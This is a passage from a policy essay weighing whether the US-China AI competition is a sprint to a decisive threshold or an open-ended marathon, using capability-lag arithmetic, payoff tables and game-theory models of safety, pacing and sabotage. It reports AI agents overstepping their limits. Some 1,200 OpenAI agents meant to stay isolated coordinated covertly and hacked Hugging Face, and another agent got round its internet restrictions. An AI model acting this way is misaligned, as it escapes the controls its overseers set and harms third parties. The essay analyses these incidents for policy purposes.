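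If AI capability doubles every year, a follower four months behind is only slightly less capable than the leader. If capability starts doubling every month, the same four-month lag leaves the leader 16 times as capable as the follower, even if the follower makes no mistakes. So China being only months behind doesn't by itself refute the Sprint view, because the size of the capability gap also depends on the speed of progress.

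The same formula shows that copying matters more when capability grows faster. If capability doubles every month, a follower who cuts the lag from four months to one reduces the gap from a factor of 16 to a factor of 2. If it doubles every year, the same cut reduces the gap only from a factor of 1.26 to 1.06. Both sides would therefore have far more reason to steal models and to guard them during an intelligence explosion.

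"Sixteen times as capable" makes sense for something an analyst can count, such as how many automated researchers of a given quality a data centre can run. But sixteen times as many researchers don't make sixteen times as many discoveries, because they duplicate one another's work and wait for the same experiments. Calling a country sixteen times as strong would be even odder. Monthly doubling is also a demanding assumption when a training run takes three months.

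### How long rivals stay behind

Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. DeepSeek's R1 also came four months after OpenAI's comparable o1, the first OpenAI model to work through a problem at length before answering. Rhodium Group gives a wider range for China's lag since 2023, three to fourteen months. These figures don't show followers falling steadily further behind in time. But if progress sped up over the same period, the gap in capability could have grown even while the lag stayed the same.

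The published lags contain errors in both directions. Laboratories use their newest models internally before they release them, so the real lead may be longer than the gap between release dates. But Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models private, in which case the lag of open models overstates how far behind China is.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson point out that laboratories change places on the leaderboards every month or so. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. But these changes are among American companies, and the best models have stayed American throughout. The turnover is therefore good evidence that no company has an unassailable lead, but much weaker evidence that no country has one.

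Arbel and Tokson's main objection is that knowledge about AI spreads to competitors. OpenAI said little about how o1 worked, but its release showed competitors that the approach could succeed, and they redirected their efforts towards it. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models through more than 16 million exchanges from roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A leader that speeds up may therefore help its rivals speed up too.

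Theft would be faster than imitation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five security levels, of which only the highest would reliably stop a determined attempt at theft by a major state. Observers generally put AI companies at the second or third level, and moving up would take far more than a few months. In his annual essay, *2025 letter*, the China analyst Dan Wang (2025) likewise expects that if American laboratories reached superintelligence, Chinese ones would probably follow closely.

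A defender of the Sprint view can answer that the leaks so far have been slow. R1's four months were quick by past standards, but with monthly doublings they would have left DeepSeek sixteen times behind. A laboratory can also keep a powerful model to itself, which makes distillation much harder because outsiders never see the model's answers. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, although they think AI is easier to copy because less of it depends on industrial know-how.

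A stolen model also needs chips to run on. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official now at Stanford, wrote in Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that American companies controlled roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%. If each side ran the same model on all its chips, the American side would run seven copies for every Chinese one. Anthropic cites an estimate that the American advantage would be about elevenfold under stricter chip controls. This advantage matters more as AI takes over research, because the copies would then be doing the research.

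This is the best answer to the leaks, and it supports a large lead without depending on secrecy. It is weaker if ideas spread freely and extra researchers add little.

Secrecy could also backfire. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* argues that sharing improvements between laboratories can make the whole field self-amplifying, even if no laboratory would be on its own. A laboratory that cut itself off to protect its lead might then lose the acceleration that made the lead valuable.

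Arbel and Tokson also doubt that recursive self-improvement would give a durable advantage. They argue that gains from scale shrink and that the final limits will probably be hardware and electricity, where China is strong. Unless returns are exponential, they say, rivals will catch up as soon as their own systems enter the same cycle. That last point is mistaken if the acceleration lasts, because a follower who enters the cycle four months late and goes through it at the same speed remains four months late, and the capability gap stays wide until progress slows.

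### From a large lead to dominance

Even a large lead in AI may not let a country dominate its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine numbered levels of AI capability, where it may take level 30 to dominate a rival at level 15. A country at level 30 would then have won very little if its rival had reached level 29. Advocates of racing seem to assume instead that at some level AI dominates everything weaker, including AI one level below. The Cipher Brief similarly calls AI a continuous technology with no single threshold.

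The Sprint reply is that an intelligence explosion could open that kind of distance. No single level has to be decisive if the leader can climb fifteen levels before the follower climbs one. This is a fair reply, but it changes the claim, because the threshold is now the speed at which a lag of a few months becomes overwhelming. That speed depends on how far behind the rival is. A country whose nearest competitor was two years behind would reach the threshold sooner than one whose competitor was two weeks behind.

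Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also respond to the argument from an intelligence explosion. They argue that a decisive strategic advantage requires someone to stay in control of the AI that provides it, and that very fast development makes losing control more likely. There is already some evidence of this danger. Chan and colleagues describe how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to complete cyber tests in isolation, coordinated over a makeshift message board and hacked into the company Hugging Face.

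If the leader loses control, the race may still have had a finish line, but no country will have won by crossing it. The objection is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that there is a prize than to doubt that there is a threshold. Advocates of a lead reply that it gives the leader time to be cautious. Anthropic argues that laboratories under pressure from a close rival release models sooner and test them less. The advocates' reply is plausible only if the leader actually uses its lead to work on safety, which would shorten the lead.

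Anthropic says that a regime with a new capability in targeting or finding software flaws could put it to military use "in weeks, not years". Ding thinks armed forces will take far longer. He cites three OpenAI engineers who built a product without writing any code by hand. They had to redesign their own jobs, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's mistakes. An army is much larger and would probably take longer to adapt. Ding concedes in ChinAI that recursive self-improvement could make AI spread faster than earlier technologies.

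Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to military dominance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the disagreement over whether AI could overcome it. Some analysts worry that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that nothing gets through. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat such schemes, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Arbel and Tokson add that many of China's nuclear systems are not on networks that an AI could attack.

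The cheap countermeasures that Soviet engineers proposed against SDI lend some support to Fearon's argument, though neither side ever tested them. History also can't rule out that a superintelligence would think of weapons nobody has prepared for.

A country could instead achieve dominance economically, by using millions of automated researchers to develop better medicines, materials and machines until its rival could no longer compete. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI matches expert AI researchers at today's running costs, one leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of such researchers. They also warn that generally superhuman AI might not speed up other technologies much, because scientific experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulation take time. Even a country that could design almost anything would need factories to build it, and China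 has more of them than the United States.

Cunningham and colleagues have a related doubt. AI could rapidly improve at a narrow skill, such as making AI algorithms more efficient, without getting much better at the broader work an economy needs. Its owner would then gain little from winning the race in AI research.

### Whether dominance would last

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage", defined it as an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". Arbel and Tokson argue that the only lasting ways to achieve this are to conquer the rival, to destroy its ability to do AI research and monitor it forever, or to threaten it with annihilation. They argue that anyone who wants to win in this sense should admit it openly.

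Wang compares AI to the atomic bomb, which the United States also failed to keep to itself. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the first American ones. The United States was the only country with the bomb during that long lag, but it didn't use those years to stop its rival from getting one.

In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen writes that the race for the bomb mattered in 1945 because the Second World War would have ended differently if Germany or Japan had built it first. Being second or third mattered much less in the Cold War. He concludes that AI is a race only if it surpasses even nuclear weapons and if the United States and China are already in a struggle for survival like the Second World War.

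The comparison has a weakness that favours the Sprint view. An AI system may help to build its successor, which a bomb cannot do. A leader in AI might also be able to hold a rival back without going to war, for example by sabotaging its data centres, though the rival could try the same. Anthropic expects a strong American lead to attract allies and the best scientists, who would strengthen it further.

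But these are reasons to expect a long lead, and a permanent lead requires much more. A rival that still has its scientists, power stations and nuclear weapons can keep trying to catch up. Unless the leader is willing to stop its rival by force or threats, it has to stay ahead every year, which is the Marathon view. Of the five steps, this one has the least evidence.

### A race with several prizes

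Kahl and Mitre object to the idea of a single AI race and describe five. One is a "race to the bottom", in which both countries cut corners on safety, and both should want to avoid it. A country could win the race for AGI and do badly in the others.

By January 2026 Kahl had gone further, predicting in Foreign Affairs an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which each country leads in different parts of AI and neither wins outright. In *Colin Kahl on The Myth of the AI Race*, an episode of the podcast What Comes Next, he said the United States would lead in frontier models and online AI services, and China in robotics and "good enough" infrastructure for other countries. He thought Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to approved Chinese customers made this split more likely, because China could use the chips to spread its cheaper technology.

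Wang prefers to talk about winning "the AI future" rather than the AI race. For him, that means building more power stations, reviving American manufacturing, and getting companies and workers to use the technology, as well as making good models. He warns that otherwise China might do better once computing power is no longer the main constraint.

At a party in San Francisco, someone told Wang that nobody need worry about manufacturing any more, because AI would solve it. Wang tells the story to show how people in the city think, but the same claim underlies the Sprint view's reply to Kahl. If a sufficiently capable AI can design robots, run factories and find new sources of power, the winner of the race in models would win the other races a few years later. Anthropic makes a milder version of this argument when it ranks intelligence above adoption and sales abroad because, it argues, better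 models drive both.

Kahl's description fits 2026 better. China leads in robots without having the best models, and the American lead in models has not yet brought American factories back. Anthropic itself allows that China could make up for slightly weaker AI by putting it to use faster. But the present division of strengths can't show what would happen after a threshold, because the claim is that things would then be different. The Sprint reply would be stronger if countries with better models began to close gaps in robotics or energy that they had failed to close before.

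### Temporary leads and separate thresholds

AI rivalry could also fall between a permanent victory and an endless contest, if a threshold exists but crossing it affects the outcome less than in the Sprint view. AGI could be such a threshold. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) defines AGI as AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks, and such AI could arrive without an intelligence explosion and without giving anyone dominance.

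A lead could also be large and then disappear. Suppose that two countries are roughly level when the leader's AI begins to double in capability every month. It does so for a year and then stops, because further research has become too hard. The follower's AI goes through the same year of growth, starting four months later.

After four months the leader is 16 times as capable as the follower, and it stays that far ahead for the next eight months. Then the leader stops improving while the follower continues, and four months later they are level again. For a year in the middle of this period, the leader is at least four times as capable.

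The value of that year depends on what the leader can finish in it. A year is long enough to find and repair thousands of flaws in one's own software, as the Firefox developers did on a small scale with Mythos Preview, and the repairs stay useful after the rival has caught up. But a year is too short to build a fleet or open a rare-earth mine, unless AI greatly speeds up construction as well as design.

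The example assumes that the follower can repeat the leader's progress at the same speed. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Jake Sullivan, formerly President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman identify this as one of the main uncertainties. Some people expect rivals to imitate each breakthrough quickly, while others expect catching up to become slower and more expensive. If the follower needed two years to repeat what the leader did in one, it would catch up 28 months after the leader began, instead of 16.

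AI could also cross thresholds at different times in different fields. Chan and colleagues think it could become superhuman in cyber operations and mathematics long before it is superhuman in general. A system can test its own answers quickly in those fields, but in biology it has to wait for laboratory results, which are slow, costly and often unclear.

| Field | Why a lead could grow quickly | What could hold the leader back |
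|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | AI can find flaws in software and test attacks at once | Defenders can use AI too |
| AI research | Success is easy to measure and better systems go straight back to work | Scarce computing power and long training runs |
| Biology | AI can speed up the design of viruses and vaccines | Slow experiments; people must still make and distribute vaccines |
| Robots and factories | AI can improve designs and control software | Buildings, materials and supply chains |
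| Nuclear forces | AI might locate hidden missiles and submarines | Countermeasures, and systems that are not on networks |

An early threshold is most likely in cyber operations. Chan and colleagues name cyberspace as an area where a state could turn a modest lead into a decisive one, and even Furman makes an exception for it. But the advantage might be brief, because the defender's next model could find and fix the same flaws.

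A threshold in AI research would matter most, because AI that sped up its own development could bring other thresholds closer. Such AI would still face the limits in the right-hand column. For example, a laboratory could double the quality of its designs several times before a factory got its building permit.

On this view, the two countries could hold decisive leads in different areas at the same time. The United States might be able to break into almost any Chinese network while only China could build drones by the million. Neither could safely ignore the other, and each would try to turn its advantage into something useful before losing it. The United States would probably lose its advantage first, because a rival can copy software much faster than it can build factories.

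## How fast to go when the finish line is uncertain

A government has to choose a pace for its AI effort before anyone knows whether a decisive threshold exists. Webster's sprinters and marathoners each recommend the pace that suits their own forecast. A government that trusts neither forecast can still compare the consequences of each pace if the forecast behind it is wrong.

### What a sprint has to gain

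Suppose that a government can either sprint or pace itself, and that the four possible outcomes have these invented values:

| | A threshold exists | No threshold exists |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 100 | 50 |
| Pace | 40 | 80 |

A sprint pays best if there is a threshold to reach. Otherwise it uses up money that could have gone into adoption, ships or power lines. If *p* is the chance that a threshold exists, a sprint is worth 100*p* + 50(1 − *p*) and pacing is worth 40*p* + 80(1 − *p*). The sprint comes out ahead when *p* is above one third. Another way to write this is

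$$\text{break-even chance}=\frac{30}{30+d},$$

where 30 is what a sprint loses if there is no threshold (80 − 50) and *d* is what it gains if there is one (here 100 − 40, or 60). Someone who gave each of the five steps in the argument for a lasting threshold an 80% chance would put *p* at about 33%, so this table would leave them almost exactly undecided.

If a government that sprints across the threshold also has a 10% chance of causing a disaster worth −200, for example by losing control of its AI, the sprint is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200, or 70. Its gain falls to 30, and the break-even chance rises to one half.

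But a rival's sprint could cause the same disaster, so pacing isn't safe either. If the rival will sprint anyway, pacing is worth only 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 200, or 16. How this affects the choice depends on how the two risks combine and how the rival responds.

| | Sprinting, if a threshold exists | Pacing, if a threshold exists | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk of disaster | 100 | 40 | 33% |
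| Only one's own sprint is risky | 70 | 40 | 50% |
| Rival sprints regardless; only the first crossing is risky | 70 | 16 | 36% |
| Rival sprints regardless; each side's crossing is risky | 43 | 16 | 53% |
| Rival sprints only if one does so oneself; each crossing is risky | 43 | 40 | 91% |

If only the first crossing is risky and the rival will sprint regardless, caution doesn't reduce the risk, and the case for sprinting is almost as strong as it would be with no risk. This is the common argument that someone else will build the dangerous technology anyway. The argument is weaker if the second crossing is dangerous too, because a government that joins the sprint raises the total risk from 10% to 19%. It also fails if the rival would slow down in return.

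The table favors sprinters in one respect, because it lists the full prize for them even when both sides sprint. If a sprinter instead has only an even chance of winning, and coming second is worth no more than pacing, the 36% rises to 53%.

The size of the prize matters just as much. If crossing the threshold were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the original break-even chance would fall to 3%, so people who believe in a permanent advantage can reasonably favour a sprint even when a threshold is unlikely. But they should give equal weight to the possibility of a permanent disaster. If the sprint carried a 10% chance of losing 10,000, its value would be negative even with the larger prize, however likely the threshold was.

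### Hedging

Real governments don't have to choose a pace once and for all, although this section has assumed so far that they do. Marshall expected great uncertainty about how the Soviet Union would respond to American moves. In a passage Andre quotes, he proposed that the Pentagon hedge by preparing several "robust options" and choosing among them once it saw how Moscow was reacting.

A government that buys an option pays a little now and the rest only if it needs to. This differs from insuring against every possible danger, which Marshall criticised in 1972 as unaffordable.

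Suppose the government paces itself, gives up 5 units of value to keep the ability to sprint later, and then finds out whether there is a threshold. If there is, it sprints, but because it starts late, the sprint is worth 85 instead of 100. If the chance of a threshold is one third, this plan is worth about 77, while sprinting from the start and pacing throughout are each worth about 67.

The advantage disappears if a late sprint is worth less than 55. That is quite possible if AI improves itself quickly, because a few months' delay could then leave a country far behind. Hedging therefore works worst when a government would most want to change its mind. Webster recommends the marathon partly because a government can scale it up, but this argument is weaker the less likely the government is to scale up in time.

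Some investments are worth making on either view, so a government can make them without waiting.

| Investment | If a threshold is near | If the contest has no end |
|---|---|---|
| Power stations and grid connections | Run training sites, if they open in time | Serve users for decades |
| Protection of model weights from theft | Stops a rival from copying a decisive model | Preserves a lead of some months |
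| Testing models for dangerous behaviour | Lowers the chance of disaster | Gives hospitals and armies reason to trust them |
| Visas for researchers | Bring help at once | Bring help for whole careers |
| Far more of this year's chips than customers will pay for | May decide the race | Become obsolete before they earn their cost |
| New rare-earth mines | Open too late | Remove a lasting weakness |
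| Training ordinary engineers to use AI | Takes too long | Speeds up diffusion |

Power, security, testing and visas are worthwhile under both views. Extra chips are worthwhile only if there is a threshold, while mines and engineering courses are worthwhile only if the contest lasts a long time. A government can still hedge on chips, mines and courses without funding them in full. For example, it can prepare sites with power and permits but leave them empty, so that it can add chips within months, or it can pay a mining company to survey a deposit and obtain its licences.

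### Signs that would justify a switch

Moving towards a sprint would make sense if AI research kept accelerating while the supply of chips and researchers stayed the same, which would suggest that improvement was sustaining itself. It would also make sense if Chinese models fell more months behind American ones, or if better models began to close gaps in robotics and energy. Washington should take notice if Beijing moved its scarce chips into one or two laboratories.

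A slower pace would make more sense if followers kept catching up within a few months even after Washington had closed the loopholes in its chip controls, or if each doubling of research effort produced less progress than the one before. A serious loss of control over an AI system would also be a reason to slow down, as would a rival's willingness to accept inspections.

Acceleration makes the prize more credible, but it also gives developers less time to notice that a system has gone wrong, so both *p* and the chance of disaster in the payoff table would rise. A government that looked only at *p* would decide to sprint, when it might be right to seek an agreement quickly.

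Governments should choose the measurements and cut-off points in advance. Laboratories, chipmakers and armed services all benefit from particular results, and a bad number is much easier to explain away when nobody has agreed beforehand what would count as bad. The laboratories' own staff will also see an acceleration first, so a government that relies on published models may learn of it months late.

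### How a near prize affects safety

The expected length of a race can also change how carefully competitors behave. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled this in *To regulate or not*, with teams competing for supremacy in a field of AI.

To win, a team must complete *W* steps of development. A safe team pays a cost *c* at every step and moves at speed 1. A reckless team pays nothing and moves at speed *s* > 1, so it needs only *W/s* steps. At every step, the two teams share product revenue *b* in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a much larger prize *B*, which the teams split if they finish together.

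A team that is reckless throughout has a chance *r* of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. At each step, monitors may also catch it, and it then loses that step's revenue.

Teams can be always safe, always reckless, or conditionally safe, which means starting safely and then copying the other team's previous move. In a simulated population of 100, players tend to imitate those who are more successful.

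Whether a race is short or long depends on how the prize per step, *B/W*, compares with the revenue per step, *b*. In the main example, the prize *B* is 10,000 and *b* is 4. If the race has 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 per step, far more than the revenue. If it has a million steps, the prize is worth only 0.01 per step, and hardly anyone would risk a steady income for that.

In a short race, only the prize matters. Two safe teams get *B*/2 each. Two reckless teams also get *B*/2 each if they avoid a setback, but they get it *s* times sooner. Han and colleagues compare average earnings per step, so the teams do better if both are safe when 1 > (1 − *r*)*s*, or

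$$r>1-\frac{1}{s}.$$

Each team's private temptation is greater. A reckless team takes all of *B* from a safe opponent and half from a reckless one, which adds up to 1.5*B*. A safe team gets half from a safe opponent and nothing from a reckless one, which adds up to 0.5*B*. That threefold difference means that safe behaviour spreads only when

$$r>1-\frac{1}{3s}.$$

If recklessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the two conditions divide short races into three zones.

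| Chance of a setback | Best for the teams together | What spreads | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Recklessness | Recklessness | Harmful, because it gives up the gains from speed |
| 33% to 78% | Safety | Recklessness | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Safety | Safety | Little or none |

With more than two teams, regulation helps over a wider range of risks, because it becomes more likely that at least one team will be reckless and win.

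In a long race, safe and conditionally safe teams usually take over, and teams can even be too cautious. If *c* is 1 and nobody monitors the teams, two safe teams each earn 4/2 − 1, or 1, per step. Two reckless teams can each expect 2(1 − *r*), which is more whenever *r*, the chance of a setback, is below 50%. Caution can still spread at some of these lower risks. A regulator who wanted to raise the teams' average earnings would then monitor them less and encourage risk-taking.

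The conclusion that safety rules can do harm depends on whose welfare counts. Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the average earnings of the competitors. In their main model, a setback hurts only the team that caused it. In an extension, it also hurts other competitors, but neither version includes bystanders. The result therefore seems more relevant to unreliable chatbots than to an AI that escapes control or helps start an epidemic.

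The finding about time is more useful, and it supports the Marathon view. People who think a huge prize is a few steps away have more reason to cut corners than people who expect to sell AI products for decades. This is true even if the prize turns out not to exist. The rapid growth of AI revenue since 2025 may have made caution somewhat more attractive by raising *b*, although the laboratories' confidence that they are close to AGI has the opposite effect.

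### Racing without a finish line

Competitors in a long race are not always careful, however. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analysed a two-firm contest with no finish line and found that both firms may still race.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). Its profits grow with its own capability and shrink as its rival's capability grows. The safe level of capability rises with progress in safety research and institutions, at a constant rate *g* that is slower than full speed. This level is unrelated to the threshold in the Sprint view. Once the more advanced firm passes the safe level, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk rises or stays the same as that firm gets further above the safe level, and it continues during a pause until the safe level catches up.

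Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, in which neither firm can gain by changing only its own plan. In one plan, both firms always race. In the other, which they call pacing, a leader that is not too far above the safe level stops or slows until its rival catches up, and then both advance no faster than safety does.

The outcome depends on the danger of racing, which they summarise in a single rate, λ. If α is the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability and β is the rate at which they fall with its rival's, the main result is:

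| Danger of racing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
| λ between the two limits | Both racing and pacing |
| λ above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

The limits are 0.5 and 1 when α = 2, β = 1 and safety advances at half of full speed. They fall to 0.1 and 0.2 if safety advances at nine tenths of full speed. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms give up less growth by waiting for it.

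Between the limits, each firm's best plan depends on what it expects the other to do. In one example, a leader faces a rival that always races. Racing at once gives the leader 0.3448 per unit of its starting profit, while slowing until the rival catches up and then racing again gives it 0.3396. The leader therefore races, although the gain is only about 1.5%. If each firm expected the other to pace itself, both would be better off.

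A patient firm also has more reason to pace itself, because the danger grows as a race goes on and the firm gives more weight to what happens later. A government that plans for decades should therefore find pacing more attractive than one that cares mainly about the next two years. Patience makes no difference if the danger stays constant throughout the race.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder. Suppose a firm can keep its new models secret for four months and safety advances at half of full speed. The firm can then race in secret and gain a lead equal to two months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing is sustainable only if the period of secrecy is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the laboratories could shorten it.

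They think the results might also apply to the United States and China, but the fit is imperfect. The firms in their model care only about profit, and would find pacing easier if they also counted the harm to everyone else. Safety in the model improves at the same rate whatever the firms do, but a real laboratory can move researchers from capabilities to safety. Pacing also requires the leader to let its rival catch up, which would be very hard for Washington to accept. Anthropic, for example, wants a large American lead partly so that American laboratories have time to be careful.

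The leader can also wait too long to pause. In the model, if capabilities are already far above the safe level, the leader keeps racing because pausing would sacrifice too much growth and leave it in danger for too long. An agreement on pace is therefore easier to reach before the firms think they urgently need one.

### What a long horizon does to agreements

In the Marathon view, each side loses less by pausing because no rival is about to win. A long contest also gives each side time to punish cheating.

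Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two countries agree to limit the speed of their most dangerous research. Each earns 3 a year while both comply. A country that cheats earns 5 in the first year, but the agreement then ends and it earns 1 a year from then on. If there is a chance *q* each year that the contest will continue for another year, complying pays when

$$\frac{3}{1-q}\ge 5+\frac{q}{1-q},$$

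which requires *q* to be at least one half. An expected threshold lowers *q*, because a country that wins decisively no longer has to fear punishment. If both countries thought there was a 60% chance each year that someone would cross the threshold, the agreement would fail even though both would have done better by keeping it.

The calculation assumes that each country can tell when the other has cheated. It also leaves out hostility, which can make a country value its rival's losses for their own sake. Cold War rivals had decades to punish each other but still built weapons for much of that time.

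A long rivalry can be dangerous even if the risk in any single year is small. Suppose that competition leads the two countries to skip tests and rush releases, and that this creates a 1% chance of disaster each year. After eleven years the total chance is higher than the sprint's 10% risk in the payoff table, and after thirty years it is 26%. Someone who rejects a sprint as reckless should therefore also ask how much risk a marathon would involve each year.

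Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which players act as governments and technology companies trying to develop transformative AI. Even when players agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety, they found it hard to trust one another, and deception was common. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate. The organisers also came to think that an agreement between states with opposing ideologies often had to guarantee each side's independence and values.

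These are the recollections of the game's three main organisers, and one of the game's purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Players may also deceive more freely than governments do, because they lose nothing when the game ends. But players distrusted each other even though cheating had few real rewards, so their distrust is hard to attribute to national interest or greed.

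### Deterrence by sabotage

If agreements are too hard to trust, a state might rely on threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

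According to one argument, a state's project to build superintelligence gives a rival cause for alarm whether it succeeds or fails. If the state keeps control of the superintelligence, it can dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. The rival therefore has a reason to act before the project is finished. It could begin by spying and then secretly corrupt the training data or the model itself. If that was not enough, it could attack the cooling systems or nearby power plants with cyberweapons, and as a last resort it could fire missiles at the data centre.

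Hendrycks and colleagues think defending against all this is impractical. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and spies or hackers might still get in.

They prefer this standoff to two other proposals. In their view, a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and because neither side could verify that the other had stopped. An American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would be visible from space, and China would not wait for it to succeed.

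A credible threat of sabotage would make sprinting less attractive. In the payoff table, suppose sabotage has an even chance of stopping a sprint, and a stopped sprinter ends up no better off than if it had paced itself. With the original 10% risk of disaster, the sprint's value falls from 70 to 55, and the break-even chance rises from one half to two thirds.

Critics can object that a state needs to know when its rival has crossed the line. A better training method may exist only as a few files on a laboratory's computers, which makes it harder to detect than a missile test. The same data centre may serve customers in the morning and run research in the afternoon. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise part of this problem and propose inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report whether a site was complying without revealing its code. They also want states to agree on a ladder of escalation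 and to build large data centres away from cities.

The least dangerous forms of sabotage are also poor deterrents. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong by chance, which makes secret attacks hard to detect. But a government that mistakes an attack for bad luck will not learn that its rival is enforcing a limit, and will try again. Open attacks make the limit clear but could start a war.

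The threatened loss is also much smaller than in the nuclear case. A nuclear attack would destroy a country, while sabotage might destroy a data centre and a year's work. A government that believed the prize for winning was permanent could accept that risk and keep a copy of its model elsewhere. Its rival might also not dare to bomb a nuclear-armed country.

The games offer some support to both sides of this argument. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI, which fits the prediction that states will resist defeat. But the winner had sprinted anyway in those games, which suggests that the threat of force does not reliably prevent a sprint.

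Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the standoff will push states towards inspections and then give way to safer AI development. They do not intend it to last for decades. But if the Marathon view is correct, there may be no clear moment when the danger has passed. Each side would have to keep judging whether the other's latest data centre was a bid for dominance, and one wrong judgment in thirty years could start a war.

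### The slowdowns of 2026

By the autumn of 2026, the choice of pace had become a practical question. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon supported Amodei's September call to pace AI. In an open letter, more than 1,300 signatories asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading firms from competition.

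Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination within the industry, and then cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to a September 2026 report by the Indian news agency ANI. In Fudenberg and Koh's model this is a sensible place to start, because evaluators shorten the time in which a firm can race undetected, although admitting them doesn't commit either company to slowing down.

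OpenAI slowed down for a time after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company said it had delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) until 28 August and paused some other training for two weeks. In late September it announced a broader pause in the training and testing of its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) links this pause to an agent that got round its internet restrictions on 20 September. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

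These pauses show that a leading laboratory can stop without waiting for its competitors. They are weaker evidence that laboratories will pace one another, since OpenAI was responding to failures of its own systems. A company that has just lost control of its agents has its own reasons to stop, such as the risk of lawsuits and lost customers. Pacing would require it to hold back a model that seemed to be working well. The August pauses were also short. On the Marathon view, a delay of a few weeks matters little, though it would matter a lot if capability were doubling every month.

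On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Auditors could help competitors trust one another if they reported their findings, but in Han and colleagues' model monitoring works because a team that gets caught loses revenue. A company that broke the accord would mainly lose reputation. Chinese companies have not signed it, so it cannot ease an American laboratory's fear that a Chinese one will press ahead.

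Washington and Beijing have begun to talk about AI directly. Their teams discussed it during trade consultations in the week before Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two presidents then agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The Trump administration prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the dialogue's name does not mean that either government expects to reach a threshold soon. The dialogue is to cover both risks and benefits, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

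The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave more detail in a speech on 10 November, covered by The Straits Times in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected Trump and Xi to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. The two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. He also said they would keep competing and should have no illusions about their differences.

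The incident channel is modest but useful. If a laboratory's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese network, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake the break-in for an attack by the American government. An early warning from Washington could prevent retaliation. The channel would be more valuable if either country adopted a policy of sabotage, because both would then have more reason to suspect an attack whenever a data centre failed.

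Repeated meetings may also help, because a government that expects to see its rival again within weeks has more to lose by breaking a promise. The Shenzhen meeting was to be the third between Trump and Xi in 2026, and The Straits Times reported plans for a fourth in Miami in December. Since the AI talks developed alongside trade negotiations, each side can offer tariff cuts in return for cooperation on AI, though a quarrel over tariffs could just as easily interrupt the AI talks.

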